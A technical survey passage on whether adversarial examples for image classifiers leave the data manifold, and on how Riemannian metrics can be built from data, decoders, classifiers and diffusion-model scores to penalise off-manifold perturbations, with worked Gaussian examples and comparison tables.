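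The human study doesn't test whether the images are on the manifold, since people also label ordinary adversarial examples correctly. Kollovieh and colleagues say that the construction confines their images to the diffusion model's manifold, but the added terms can pull an image away from it. In the earlier example of data spread along a horizontal axis, the score at height $h$ pulls a point back towards the axis with strength $h/\sigma^2$. If the classifier's term pushes upwards with strength $g$, the two balance above the axis, at $h=g\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $g=5$, the height is 0.05. As the noise falls to zero, this offset vanishes only if $g$ grows more slowly than $1/\sigma^2$. In Kollovieh and colleagues' own tests, the quality of synthetic images declined noticeably when they set $s_y$ to 1.

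### What "on-manifold" can mean

A generator's range may not match the data manifold. It may include images that no camera would produce and leave out real photographs. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) reports that the closest image a GAN could produce often looked quite different from the original CIFAR-10 photograph. The paper proposes using a flow model instead, which it says provides "exact manifold information" because it preserves an image's details. But a flow model consists of invertible steps, so it has a code for every possible grid of pixel values, including random noise and ordinary adversarial examples. Requiring an image to stay within the model's range therefore excludes nothing, because that range is all of pixel space.

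*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats being on the manifold as a matter of degree. Its attack uses a generative model to suppress the off-manifold part of a perturbation. A stronger generative model brings the result closer to the manifold but requires more computation. An image that counts as on-manifold under a weak model could therefore be off-manifold under a stronger one.

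Even with an ideal generator, we would still have to decide how far an image can be from the manifold and count as on it. Suppose a camera adds random noise of about one brightness level to each value of a CIFAR-10-sized photograph. The noise has L2 length $(1/255)\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.22$, so ordinary photographs lie about that far from the manifold of noise-free scenes. An adversarial perturbation of length 0.2 would move an image no further from that manifold than the noise does, though in a very unusual direction.

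Large moves along the manifold can change the true class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* describes a theorem proving that every classifier has adversarial examples when a smooth function turns Gaussian codes into images. A perfect classifier's prediction changes on the manifold only where the true class changes. For that classifier at least, the theorem's perturbations within the generator's range must change the true label, so they are not adversarial in the usual sense.

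An adversarial image must also be close to the original, even if its true label stays the same. In one ScoreAG example, removing a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark made the classifier label it a hammerhead. The image still shows a tiger shark, but the L2 distance is 18.47 and some pixel values change by 188/255. If changes of any size counted, every misclassified test photograph of a tiger shark would be an on-manifold adversarial example for every correctly classified one. The spheres are a more convincing case because the misclassified points are definitely errors and lie close to correctly classified points.

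### How much the off-manifold account still explains

The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples arise only off the manifold. It remains plausible that ordinary attacks on image classifiers work mainly by leaving the manifold. On MNIST, errors were much closer to the data than the error rate required. On the synthetic curves of Kindermans and Staats, a barely visible pixel attack did far more damage than any on-manifold attack they found. Neither result fits the idea that ordinary adversarial examples are just nearby on-manifold errors.

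For photographs, nobody has shown how much of an ordinary perturbation's effect comes from the part normal to the manifold. The attack along 500 principal directions suggests that the directions of least variance don't fully explain adversarial examples, but it doesn't separate tangent movement from normal movement. The attacks on generator codes don't answer the question either, because distances in code space and pixel space have no common unit. A fair comparison would need a measure of length that applies to both kinds of movement and accounts for where the data lie.

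## How can data define a metric that makes leaving the manifold costly?

One way to build a metric from data is to keep all of pixel space and make the length of a step depend on where the data lie. Another is to give the manifold its own coordinates and measure distances only there, but those coordinates could not describe an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which leaves the manifold. Fitting them is also prone to instability, according to Kapuśniak, Potaptchik and colleagues (2024) in *Metric Flow Matching for Smooth Interpolations on the Data Manifold*.

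If we knew the tangent directions at every point, we could write down a suitable metric directly:

$$G(x)=P_T(x)+\kappa\,P_N(x).$$

Here $P_T$ keeps the tangent part of a step and $P_N$ keeps the normal part. For data along a horizontal axis and $\kappa=100$, the metric is the earlier diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100. Nobody knows $P_T$ for photographs, so each construction estimates a substitute for it from data.

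A metric $G$ on pixel space gives two ways to measure a perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$. The quicker way is to compute $\sqrt{\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta}$, which uses only the matrix at $x$ and is accurate only for small perturbations. The other is to compute the geodesic distance from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which accounts for how $G$ changes along the path but requires finding the shortest path.

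### Metrics that scale all directions equally

A metric is *conformal* if its matrix is a multiple of the identity, $G(x)=\lambda(x)I$. Making $\lambda(x)$ small near the data and large elsewhere causes shortest paths to avoid empty regions. But at any one point, the metric scales the length of every step by the same factor $\sqrt{\lambda(x)}$, whether the step is tangent or normal to the manifold. A conformal metric evaluated at the original image therefore ranks perturbations exactly as Euclidean distance does. For any $\lambda$, the one-pixel shift of strong stripes is still about sixteen times as long as a full 8/255 attack.

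Geodesic distance can separate the two, because $\lambda$ grows along a path that leaves the data. Suppose the data lie along a horizontal line with a Gaussian thickness of 0.1, and the length of a step is its Euclidean length divided by the density, with the density scaled to 1 on the line. A vertical path that starts on the line and has Euclidean length 0.05 then has length 0.052, 4% more than a path of the same Euclidean length along the line. If the vertical path has Euclidean length 0.3, its length is 3.5, about twelve times as much. So a conformal metric penalises a departure heavily only when it exceeds the thickness of the data.

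Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, study the general form of this metric,

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{p(x)^{2\beta}}\,I,$$

where $p$ is the density of the data and $\beta$ sets how strongly it matters. Its distances are called Fermat distances, after Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path, with the inverse density in the role of the refractive index.

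The usual choice, $\beta=1$, fails in high dimensions. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at a typical point is about $10^{667}$ times lower than at the centre, so the shortest path between two typical points makes a long detour through the centre. Sorrenson and colleagues propose $\beta=1/D$ for $D$ dimensions, which reduces the factor to 1.65 and makes the paths look the same for any $D$.

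That remedy can greatly weaken the metric's penalty on adversarial perturbations. In the earlier example, a perturbation makes a CIFAR-10 image about $10^{92}$ times less probable. With $\beta=1$, steps at the perturbed image are $10^{92}$ times as long as at the original, but with $\beta=1/3072$ they are only 7% longer. If $D$ were an intrinsic dimension of 26, giving $\beta=1/26$, they would be about 3,600 times as long. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on $\beta$, which the data do not determine.

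The density must also be estimated. The standard estimator infers it from distances between neighbours, but Sorrenson and colleagues found that this estimator converges extremely slowly even for a two-dimensional Gaussian. They obtained better densities from a flow model. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, however, they have no density in pixel space. Taupin and Chazal (2025), in *Fermat Distance-to-Measure*, avoid this problem by replacing the density with a smoothed distance from a point to the nearest part of the data.

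Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Energy, Find the Path*, use an energy-based model instead, a network $E(x)$ that gives low values to likely inputs, with $p(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$. They build two conformal metrics from it:

$$G(x)=\big(aE(x)+b\big)I\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(x)=\big(a\,e^{-E(x)}+b\big)^{-1}I.$$

Bethune and colleagues choose the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each metric, so that $G$ is about $I$ on the data and $1000\,I$ in regions of low density. A step is therefore at most $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$ times its Euclidean length. They argue that energies remain meaningful far from the data, because training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of points that the model generates. However, energy-based models are hard to train on pixels, so for photographs they worked with the compressed codes of an autoencoder.

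### The covariance of nearby images

To treat directions differently, a metric needs to know how the data spread around each point. Ilyas and colleagues measured perturbations with the inverse covariance of a whole Gaussian class. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) instead uses the covariance $\Sigma(x)$ of a point's neighbours. With a small constant $\rho$ added so that the inverse exists, the metric is

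$$G(x)=\big(\Sigma(x)+\rho I\big)^{-1}.$$

Close neighbours on a smooth manifold differ mainly in tangent directions, so the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma(x)$ approximate those directions. Using $\Sigma(x)^{-1}$ as the metric therefore makes steps along them short.

For images, the constant $\rho$ alone determines the length of a step in most directions. Fifty neighbours of a CIFAR-10 image span at most 50 directions, which leaves at least 3,022 in which they do not vary. A unit step in any of those has length $1/\sqrt\rho$, even if it is a tangent direction that the neighbours miss. The full matrix is also large, with about 23 billion entries for one image at ImageNet size, or 90 gigabytes in single precision.

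Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2016), in *A Locally Adaptive Normal Distribution*, reduce the cost by keeping only the diagonal. For pixel value $j$ the entry is

$$G_{jj}(x)=\Big(\sum_n w_n(x)\,(x_{nj}-x_j)^2+\rho\Big)^{-1},\qquad w_n(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x_n-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the whole dataset and the weights favour points within about $\sigma$ of $x$. This metric, known as LAND, can stretch space only along the pixel axes. If the data lie on a line at 45 degrees in a plane, both coordinates vary equally, and a step across the line has the same length as a step along it. Shifting an object in a photograph changes many pixels together, so a diagonal metric cannot single out that change. It can recognise pixels that never vary, such as those in the corners of MNIST digits.

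LAND is defined at every point, but away from the data it can make tangent steps longer than perpendicular ones. Suppose the data spread evenly along a horizontal axis, $x$ lies at height $h$ above it, and the weights at $x$ add up to $W$. The metric's horizontal entry is $1/(W\sigma^2+\rho)$ and its vertical entry is $1/(Wh^2+\rho)$. On the axis, vertical steps are longer than horizontal ones, as intended. At height $\sigma$ the two lengths are equal, and above that vertical steps are shorter. Very far away $W$ vanishes and all steps have the same large length. The reversal happens because the formula measures spread around $x$ instead of around the neighbours' mean.

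Kapuśniak and colleagues use LAND for data with few dimensions, but note that $\sigma$ is hard to choose when there are many. For images they replace the sum over the dataset with a sum over $K$ cluster centres $c_k$:

$$G_{jj}(x)=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\omega_{jk}\,e^{-\lambda_{jk}\|x-c_k\|^2/2}+\rho\Big)^{-1}.$$

They train the weights $\omega_{jk}$ so that each sum is close to 1 at every data point. All the diagonal entries are then nearly equal on the training data, and they are equal again far away, where every sum vanishes. The formula allows lengths to differ by direction, but this training makes the metric almost conformal at the images.

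Their method, Metric Flow Matching, uses these metrics to train a generative model that turns samples of one distribution into samples of another. A network bends the straight line between two samples,

$$x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1+t(1-t)\,\varphi_t(x_0,x_1),$$

and training minimises the average of $\dot x_t^\top G(x_t)\,\dot x_t$, so that the path approximates a geodesic. Kapuśniak and colleagues prove that geodesics stay near the data if $G$ is small enough there and does not shrink towards zero far away. A conformal metric can meet both conditions, so good paths between images are no evidence that a metric distinguishes tangent from normal steps.

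On points along an arch in the plane, LAND cut the error of the reconstructed midpoint distribution from 0.61 to 0.08. The cluster metric helped much less when the model turned dog photographs into cat photographs, lowering the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 41.4 to 37.9. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values mean better images. Bethune and colleagues compared several metrics on the same photograph collection by measuring the FID of images along paths between cats and dogs.

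| Path between a cat and a dog | FID |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 42.47 |
| Geodesic, LAND | 39.17 |
| Geodesic, cluster centres | 37.98 |
| Circular arc, no data-induced metric | 32.67 |
| Geodesic, inverse density from an energy-based model | 16.47 |

The two metrics built from Euclidean distances to data points did worse than an arc that does not use the data. Both studies also ran their photograph experiments on an autoencoder's codes, which here have only 1,024 numbers per image. Measuring a pixel attack this way would require encoding the attacked image first, and the encoder might alter or discard the perturbation.

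### Learning the tangent directions by regression

Bamberger, Gosztolai and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions*, estimate the local covariance in pixel space without searching for neighbours. They take a training image $x$, add Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to get $y$, and train a network $\Gamma_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\Gamma_\theta(y)-\frac{(x-y)(x-y)^\top}{2\varepsilon}\Big\|_F^2,$$

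the summed squared error over all entries of the matrix. As with a denoiser, the best prediction is an average over the clean images that could have produced $y$, and here that average is a local covariance around $y$. They prove that, at a point on the manifold, it converges to the tangent projection $P_T$ (up to a constant factor) as the noise shrinks. Adding a small multiple of the identity and inverting gives a metric with short tangent steps and long normal ones.

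The method scales to images because the network outputs only $r$ rows of a matrix $M$, with $\Gamma=M^\top M$, and the loss can be computed without forming the full matrix $\Gamma$. For 256 × 256 colour portraits, which have 196,608 values each, one evaluation took 22 milliseconds and 514 megabytes of memory on a single graphics processor.

The rank $r$ has to be at least the intrinsic dimension $d$, and Bamberger and colleagues prove that $2d-1$ is always enough. On MNIST they used $r=100$. Two of the leading directions they found shift the digit, while the 50th and the 100th look like noise. A rank of 100 is more than enough if nearest-neighbour estimates of MNIST's dimension are right. But Stanczuk and colleagues estimate a dimension of 152 for the digit 9, and if that is right, the metric has to treat dozens of tangent directions as normal to the manifold.

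As with LAND, a complication arises away from the data. For data along a horizontal axis, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a point 0.3 above the axis, the target matrix averages 0.5 in the horizontal direction and $0.09/0.02=4.5$ in the vertical one. After inversion, a vertical step is a third as long as a horizontal step. Bamberger and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts the denoised image, rather than $y$, from $x$. This makes the vertical entry zero, so vertical steps are again the long ones. The second version is therefore the better choice for measuring a path to an adversarial example, although the convergence theorem covers only points on the manifold.

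To test the metric on images, they perturbed each image along the learned tangent directions and measured how much the features of Inception, a trained image classifier, changed. The features changed less than under random perturbations of the same length, and less than under perturbations from two score-derived metrics. This suggests that the learned directions resemble natural changes more than noise does. This evidence is indirect because the features may also stay the same when an image changes in an unnatural way that the classifier ignores.

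### Measuring distance through a decoder

A generative model offers another source of tangent directions. If a decoder $f$ turns a code $z$ into an image, a small change $v$ in the code changes the image by $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The *pullback metric* gives the step in code space the Euclidean length of the resulting step in pixel space:

$$\|v\|_{G(z)}^2=\|Jv\|^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v,\qquad G(z)=J^\top J.$$

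The matrix is small, with one row per code number, and computing it requires only derivatives of the decoder.

A decoder produces some image for every code, including codes far from any training image, so the shortest path may cut through regions where its images are meaningless. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, therefore include the decoder's uncertainty. The decoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $s(z)$ for each pixel, and the expected metric is

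$$\bar G(z)=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_s^\top J_s.$$

The second term makes paths longer where the uncertainty rises. It is zero if the standard deviation is constant, which Arvanitidis and colleagues found was common in public code. If a standard network predicts the standard deviation, its predictions away from the data are arbitrary. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead used a network whose predicted variance always grows with distance from the training codes. Grouping the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2 by the resulting distance, rather than by Euclidean distance between codes, raised the F-measure (a score for how well the groups match the true digits) from 78% to 94%.

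*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) argues that uncertainty reveals the manifold's holes and boundaries, but that deep generative models estimate this uncertainty poorly.

Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not make the pullback metric suitable for ordinary adversarial examples, because it measures steps between codes, and an image outside the decoder's range has no code. Replacing the attacked image with the closest image the decoder can produce would provide a code, but when Stutz and colleagues did this for letters with a known manifold, the closest image was almost always the original. The measured distance between the original and the attacked image would then be about zero, although the metric is meant to make that distance large.

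### Metrics defined by a classifier

A classifier can also define lengths in pixel space. The *Fisher information metric* on inputs measures how much a small step changes the predicted probabilities $q_c(x)$ of the classes $c$:

$$G(x)=\sum_c q_c(x)\,\nabla\log q_c(x)\,\nabla\log q_c(x)^\top.$$

The ten class probabilities add up to 1, so they can change in only nine independent ways. At a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix therefore assigns zero length to at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent directions, so it is not strictly a Riemannian metric.

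*Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, by Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), studies matrices of this kind on the internal features of image networks, where a full matrix would have about 40 billion entries. They add a small multiple of the identity to make every length positive. They state that they assume nothing about a manifold, and that the matrix describes how sensitive the network's output is to different changes.

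Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary illustrates how a classifier's Fisher metric differs from a data-induced metric. The classifiers $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ separate the same two classes about equally well. A vertical step has length zero under the first classifier's Fisher metric, but is ten times as long as a horizontal step under the second's. A data-induced metric would be the same for both classifiers because the data have not changed.

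A metric derived from a classifier's outputs will usually make adversarial perturbations long, because attackers choose them to change those outputs. A real change from a cat to a dog will also be long, because it changes the outputs too. Length under this metric therefore cannot show whether a perturbation has left the manifold. Testing that requires a metric estimated without the classifier under attack.

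## How is such a metric derived from a generative model's score?

A diffusion model learns the score without using the classifier under attack, and near the data the score carries information about the directions normal to the data manifold. Researchers have built metrics from the score's direction, its length, and how it changes between nearby points.

### Where the score points near the manifold

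The theorem by Stanczuk and colleagues that the score points back at the data assumes that all the data lie on a compact manifold, which means roughly that it has finite extent and no missing points. It also assumes that the density along the manifold is smooth and stays above some positive minimum. If a point $x$ off the manifold is close enough to have a unique nearest point $\pi(x)$ on it, then the cosine of the angle between the score at $x$ and the vector $\pi(x)-x$ tends to 1 as the noise level $\sigma$ falls to zero.

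The case of a line in the plane shows why. Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis with density $p_0$, and consider a point at position $a$ and height $h$. Gaussian noise acts independently on the two coordinates, so the blurred density is a product of a horizontal factor $q_\sigma(a)$, which is $p_0$ after blurring, and a vertical Gaussian. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$s(a,h)=\Big(\frac{d}{da}\log q_\sigma(a),\;-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

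As the noise falls, the vertical part grows without limit, while the horizontal part stays bounded because $p_0$ is smooth and never close to zero. For example, if the log-density has slope 1 along the axis and the point is 0.01 above the axis, then at $\sigma=0.1$ both parts have size 1 and the score points 45 degrees away from the vertical. At $\sigma=0.01$ the vertical part has size 100, and the angle shrinks to about 0.6 degrees.

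The theorem doesn't cover points on the manifold itself, which will matter when the point of interest is a clean photograph. If $h=0$, the vertical part of the score is zero at every noise level, and any remainder is tangent to the data.

A trained network may also depart from the theorem at low noise. Azeglio and Di Bernardo trained a diffusion model on points from a two-dimensional sphere in 100-dimensional space, then measured the angle between the learned score and the outward radius at 10,000 data points. A score pointing straight inwards would give 180 degrees. The angle was 173 degrees at step 400 of the noising process but 128 degrees at step 0, where 37% of the score's squared length lay along the radius. The poor alignment could arise because these data points lie on the sphere itself, which the theorem does not cover, or because learned scores tend to be unreliable at very low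 noise.

### Penalising steps along the score

If the score is normal to the manifold, the obvious metric makes steps along it long. Azeglio and Di Bernardo use

$$G(x)=I+\lambda\,s(x)\,s(x)^\top,\qquad \|v\|_{G(x)}^2=\|v\|^2+\lambda\,\big(s(x)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added matrix $ss^\top$ has *rank one*, meaning that it affects only one direction. A single call to the network determines the metric at a point, and nobody has to store a matrix with one row per pixel value.

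For a small step $v$, the product $s\cdot v$ is the change in the log-density. The metric therefore gives the length of a walk over a landscape whose height at each point is $\sqrt\lambda$ times the log-density. A step is longer under this metric than its Euclidean length unless it follows a contour of the landscape. Azeglio and Di Bernardo trace this construction to metrics that Hartmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 for statistical sampling.

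Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, object that a rank-one matrix accounts for only one normal direction. That is enough for a surface in three-dimensional space, but not for an image manifold, whose codimension is in the thousands.

A Gaussian example makes the objection concrete. Suppose the data have 3,072 dimensions, as CIFAR-10 does, and are centred on zero. They have variance 1 in each of 30 tangent directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 3,042 normal directions, so the "manifold" is a flat sheet with a thickness of about 0.01. Blurring adds $\sigma^2$ to every variance, and in a direction with variance $v_i$ the score is

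$$s_i(x)=-\frac{x_i}{v_i+\sigma^2}.$$

The score is a single vector, so 3,041 independent normal directions are orthogonal to it. Under the rank-one metric, a step in any of these directions has the same length as in the Euclidean metric, however large $\lambda$ is. The same is true of a tangent step orthogonal to the score.

The objection applies fully to the matrix at one point but only partly to geodesic distance. Once a path leaves the manifold, the score points back along the displacement, so moving further in the same direction adds a lot of length under the metric. Take perfectly thin, evenly spread data with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. A path that starts on the manifold and ends 0.3 away from it lowers the log-density by $0.3^2/(2\times0.01)=4.5$. Its length under the metric is therefore at least 4.5, fifteen times the Euclidean distance of 0.3, whichever normal direction it takes.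 Moving around the manifold at a constant distance from it still adds comparatively little length.

### Using only the score's length

A cruder metric discards the score's direction:

$$G(x)=\big(1+\lambda\|s(x)\|^2\big)\,I.$$

This metric is conformal, so at any one point it scales steps in every direction, tangent or normal, by the same factor. That factor is the one the rank-one metric applies to a step along the score.

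Like the inverse-density metrics, this metric draws shortest paths towards the centre of the data, because the score is zero wherever the density peaks. In the Gaussian example with $\sigma=0.1$, the score's length falls from about 549 at a typical noisy image to zero at the mean. Saito and Matsubara describe the same tendency in a metric by Yu and colleagues that uses the inverse density of noisy images. They note that very probable images tend to be smooth and lack detail, and found that images along that metric's paths lost fine texture.

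### The gap in the score Jacobian

Derivatives of the score reveal many normal directions at once. Differentiating the earlier formula for the score, $(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-x)/\sigma^2$, gives the score Jacobian:

$$J(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]}{\partial x}-I\Big)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[y\mid x]}{\sigma^2}-I\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}[y\mid x]$ is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced $x$. If the noisy image moves slightly in a tangent direction, the denoised image moves by the same amount, so the bracket is close to zero. If the noisy image moves in a normal direction, the denoiser removes the change, so the bracket is close to $-1$.

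The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches unit steps in a particular set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of $J$ should therefore fall into two groups, near zero for the tangent directions and near $1/\sigma^2$ for the normal directions. The jump between the groups is the *spectral gap*. Saito and Matsubara credit Ventura and colleagues with describing this gap in diffusion models.

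Stanczuk and colleagues found a related gap without computing any derivatives. They sampled noisy copies of one image, four times as many as it has pixel values, and used the scores at those copies as the columns of a matrix. Since the columns nearly all lie in the normal space, the matrix has one large singular value for each normal direction and a small one for each tangent direction. They estimated the intrinsic dimension by counting the small ones. On a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions of its space, this method correctly returned 1, while a method based on flat subspaces returned 98.

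On real images, the gap depends on the noise level. Saito and Matsubara computed the singular values for portraits in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on autoencoder codes of 16,384 numbers each. At low noise, hundreds of singular values were close to zero. The gap narrowed as the noise increased. In the limit of pure noise, the gap disappears because the distribution is equally wide in every direction.

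Directions other than the normal ones can also have large singular values. For a noisy point midway between two possible clean images, each $3\sigma$ away, the clean images have variance $9\sigma^2$ along the line that joins them. $J$ therefore equals $8/\sigma^2$ in that direction, eight times its size in a normal direction. A small movement along this line can switch the denoiser's output from one image to the other. A metric built from $J$ therefore also assigns large lengths to paths that cross the space between separate clusters of data.

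### A metric from the score Jacobian

Saito and Matsubara define the length of a step by how much the score changes:

$$G(x)=J(x)^\top J(x),\qquad \|v\|_{G(x)}=\|J(x)\,v\|.$$

This is a pullback metric, like the one for decoders, but it uses the score function as the map and is defined on all of pixel space. It needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. *Extracting the Data Manifold from Diffusion Models*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the same construction and stresses that the metric is not conformal.

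In the Gaussian example, $J$ multiplies a step in a direction of variance $v$ by $-1/(v+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma=0.1$, the metric gives a tangent step a length of $1/1.01\approx0.99$ per unit of Euclidean length and a normal step a length of $1/0.0101\approx99$, which is 100 times as long. At $\sigma=0.5$ the lengths are $1/1.25=0.8$ and $1/0.2501\approx4$, so the ratio falls to 5. The metric now penalises steps in all 3,042 normal directions, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on the noise level the user chooses. As the noise approaches zero, the ratio rises towards 10,000, because the length becomes inversely proportional to the variance instead of the standard deviation.

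Multiplying $J$ by its transpose ensures that no step has a negative squared length. Using $-J$ as the metric would make step lengths inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the blurred data, but it would also give some steps a negative squared length. This is because $-J$ has negative eigenvalues wherever the log-density curves upwards, as it does between two clusters. With the product, a step could still have length zero if $J$ mapped it to zero, but Saito and Matsubara find that $J$ has full rank at the noise levels they use.

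No one has to compute the whole Jacobian, which for a 3,072-dimensional image has over nine million entries. For a small number $\eta$,

$$J(x)\,v\approx\frac{s(x+\eta v)-s(x)}{\eta},$$

which takes two calls to the network. The length of a path is likewise the total change in the score along it. To find a geodesic, Saito and Matsubara place intermediate points between two images and move them until the sum of

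$$\|s(x_{i+1})-s(x_i)\|^2$$

over all neighbouring points is as small as possible. Since the score cannot change by less than the difference between its values at the two ends, $\|s(x')-s(x)\|$ is a lower bound on the distance from $x$ to $x'$. For Gaussian data the score is linear, and the bound is exact.

### Comparing denoising errors at all noise levels

Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, avoid relying on a single noise level. Their *Information-Estimation Metric* (IEM) starts from an observation $\gamma x+w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\gamma$ in each coordinate. Dividing by $\gamma$ turns this into the image plus noise of variance $1/\gamma$, so $\gamma$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. Write $p_\gamma$ for the density of the observations. The squared distance between two images is

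$$\mathrm{IEM}(x_1,x_2,\Gamma)^2=\int_0^\Gamma\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_1+w)-\nabla\log p_\gamma(\gamma x_2+w)\big\|^2\,d\gamma.$$

Both images receive the same noise $w$, the expectation averages over it, and $\Gamma$ sets the finest noise level included.

The relation between the score and the denoiser makes this easier to interpret. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the denoised versions of the two observations, the expression inside the norm is, up to sign,

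$$(x_1-x_2)-(D_1-D_2),$$

which is the part of the difference between the images that denoising removes. If the denoiser preserves the difference, as it should for a tangent movement, the contribution is close to zero. If it removes the difference completely, the full squared Euclidean distance counts at that noise level.

For a small perturbation $\epsilon$, Ohayon and colleagues show that the squared distance is approximately $\epsilon^\top G(x,\Gamma)\,\epsilon$, with the local metric

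$$G(x,\Gamma)=\int_0^\Gamma\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla^2\log p_\gamma(\gamma x+w)\big)^2\Big]d\gamma.$$

The matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2\log p_\gamma$ is the Jacobian $J$ of the score. The local metric is thus $J^\top J$, averaged over random noise and summed over noise levels with suitable weights.

For Gaussian data the integral has a closed form. In a direction with variance $v$, the observations have variance $\gamma^2v+\gamma$, so the scores at two images that differ by $\delta$ differ by $\gamma\delta/(\gamma^2v+\gamma)=\delta/(1+\gamma v)$ in size. Integrating the square gives

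$$\int_0^\Gamma\frac{\delta^2}{(1+\gamma v)^2}\,d\gamma=\frac{\Gamma\,\delta^2}{1+\Gamma v}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\delta^2}{v}\quad\text{as }\Gamma\to\infty.$$

Summing the contributions from each direction gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. With an unlimited signal-to-noise ratio, a unit step in the normal direction in the Gaussian example therefore has length $1/\sqrt{0.0001}=100$ under the metric, compared with 1 for a unit tangent step.

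Limiting $\Gamma$ can remove most of this difference. The ratio is 10 at $\Gamma=100$, where the finest noise has standard deviation 0.1, but only 1.1 at $\Gamma=1/4$. Ohayon and colleagues used $\Gamma=1/4$ in their main comparison with human judgements of image similarity, although the effect of a given value depends on how the pixel values are scaled. If the data had no thickness at all, the distance assigned to a step in the normal direction would be $\sqrt\Gamma$, which grows without limit as $\Gamma$ increases.

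| Metric in the Gaussian example | Setting | Cost of a tangent step | Cost of a normal step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score length only | any | same as normal | same as tangent | 1 |
| Rank-one, steps at right angles to the score | any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score Jacobian | $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.99 | 99 | 100 |
| Score Jacobian | $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.80 | 4.0 | 5 |
| IEM | $\Gamma=\infty$ | 1 | 100 | 100 |
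| IEM | $\Gamma=100$ | 1.0 | 9.95 | 10 |
| IEM | $\Gamma=1/4$ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

Ohayon and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited $\Gamma$, the average of the local metric over the data equals the average of $ss^\top$, which connects their metric to the rank-one form. The rank-one form captures only one direction at each image, that of the score, while the scores of a whole dataset together cover all directions.

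The IEM is a proper distance, which is zero only between identical images and obeys the triangle inequality. However, it isn't the geodesic distance of its own local metric, because it compares two images directly and ignores what lies between them. In an example with two clusters, points in different clusters were closer to each other than to points in the gap between the clusters. A short distance between two images therefore doesn't guarantee that a short path of plausible images connects them.

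### Lifting clean images into the noise

The rank-one and Jacobian metrics describe the blurred density at a chosen noise level, but an attack starts from a clean photograph. Applying either metric therefore requires a *lifting* step, which turns the photograph into a suitable noisy image.

One reason is that the network is trained on noisy images. At $\sigma=0.1$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10-sized image has length about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$, so nearly all the training inputs for that noise level lie about this far from their clean originals. A clean image presented as if it had this much noise is unlike anything in training, so the network's output may be unreliable. Setting the noise level to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the network typically has not learned the score well off the manifold at that level, as Saito and Matsubara note.

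Without lifting, the rank-one metric would be misleading even with an exact score, because a clean image lies almost on the manifold, where the score has hardly any normal component. In the Gaussian example with $\sigma=0.5$, the score at a typical clean image has size about 0.8 in each tangent direction and 0.04 in each normal direction. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the metric multiplies the Euclidean length of a typical tangent step by about 25 and that of a typical normal step by only 1.6, so it would favour leaving the data. After lifting, the factors are 28 and 63, which makes the normal step longer.

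Azeglio and Di Bernardo lift both images with the same random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. Subtracting one lifted image from the other cancels the noise, so a perturbation keeps its direction and is multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The measured length may vary with the random draw.

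Saito and Matsubara use *DDIM inversion*, which runs a deterministic version of the image generator backwards to assign each image its own noise, from which the generator can reconstruct that image. For Gaussian data, if the equation were solved exactly, inversion would multiply the difference between two images, in a direction of variance $v$, by $\sqrt{(v+\sigma^2)/v}$. At $\sigma=0.1$ that is about 10 for a normal direction and 1.005 for a tangent direction. Under the Jacobian metric, a normal step on the clean image would then be 1,000 times as long as a tangent step of the same size, compared with 100 times if both images received the same noise. At $\sigma=0.5$ the ratios are 224 with inversion and 5 with the same noise. Two studies could therefore use the same matrix at the same noise level and report very different ratios because they chose the noise differently.

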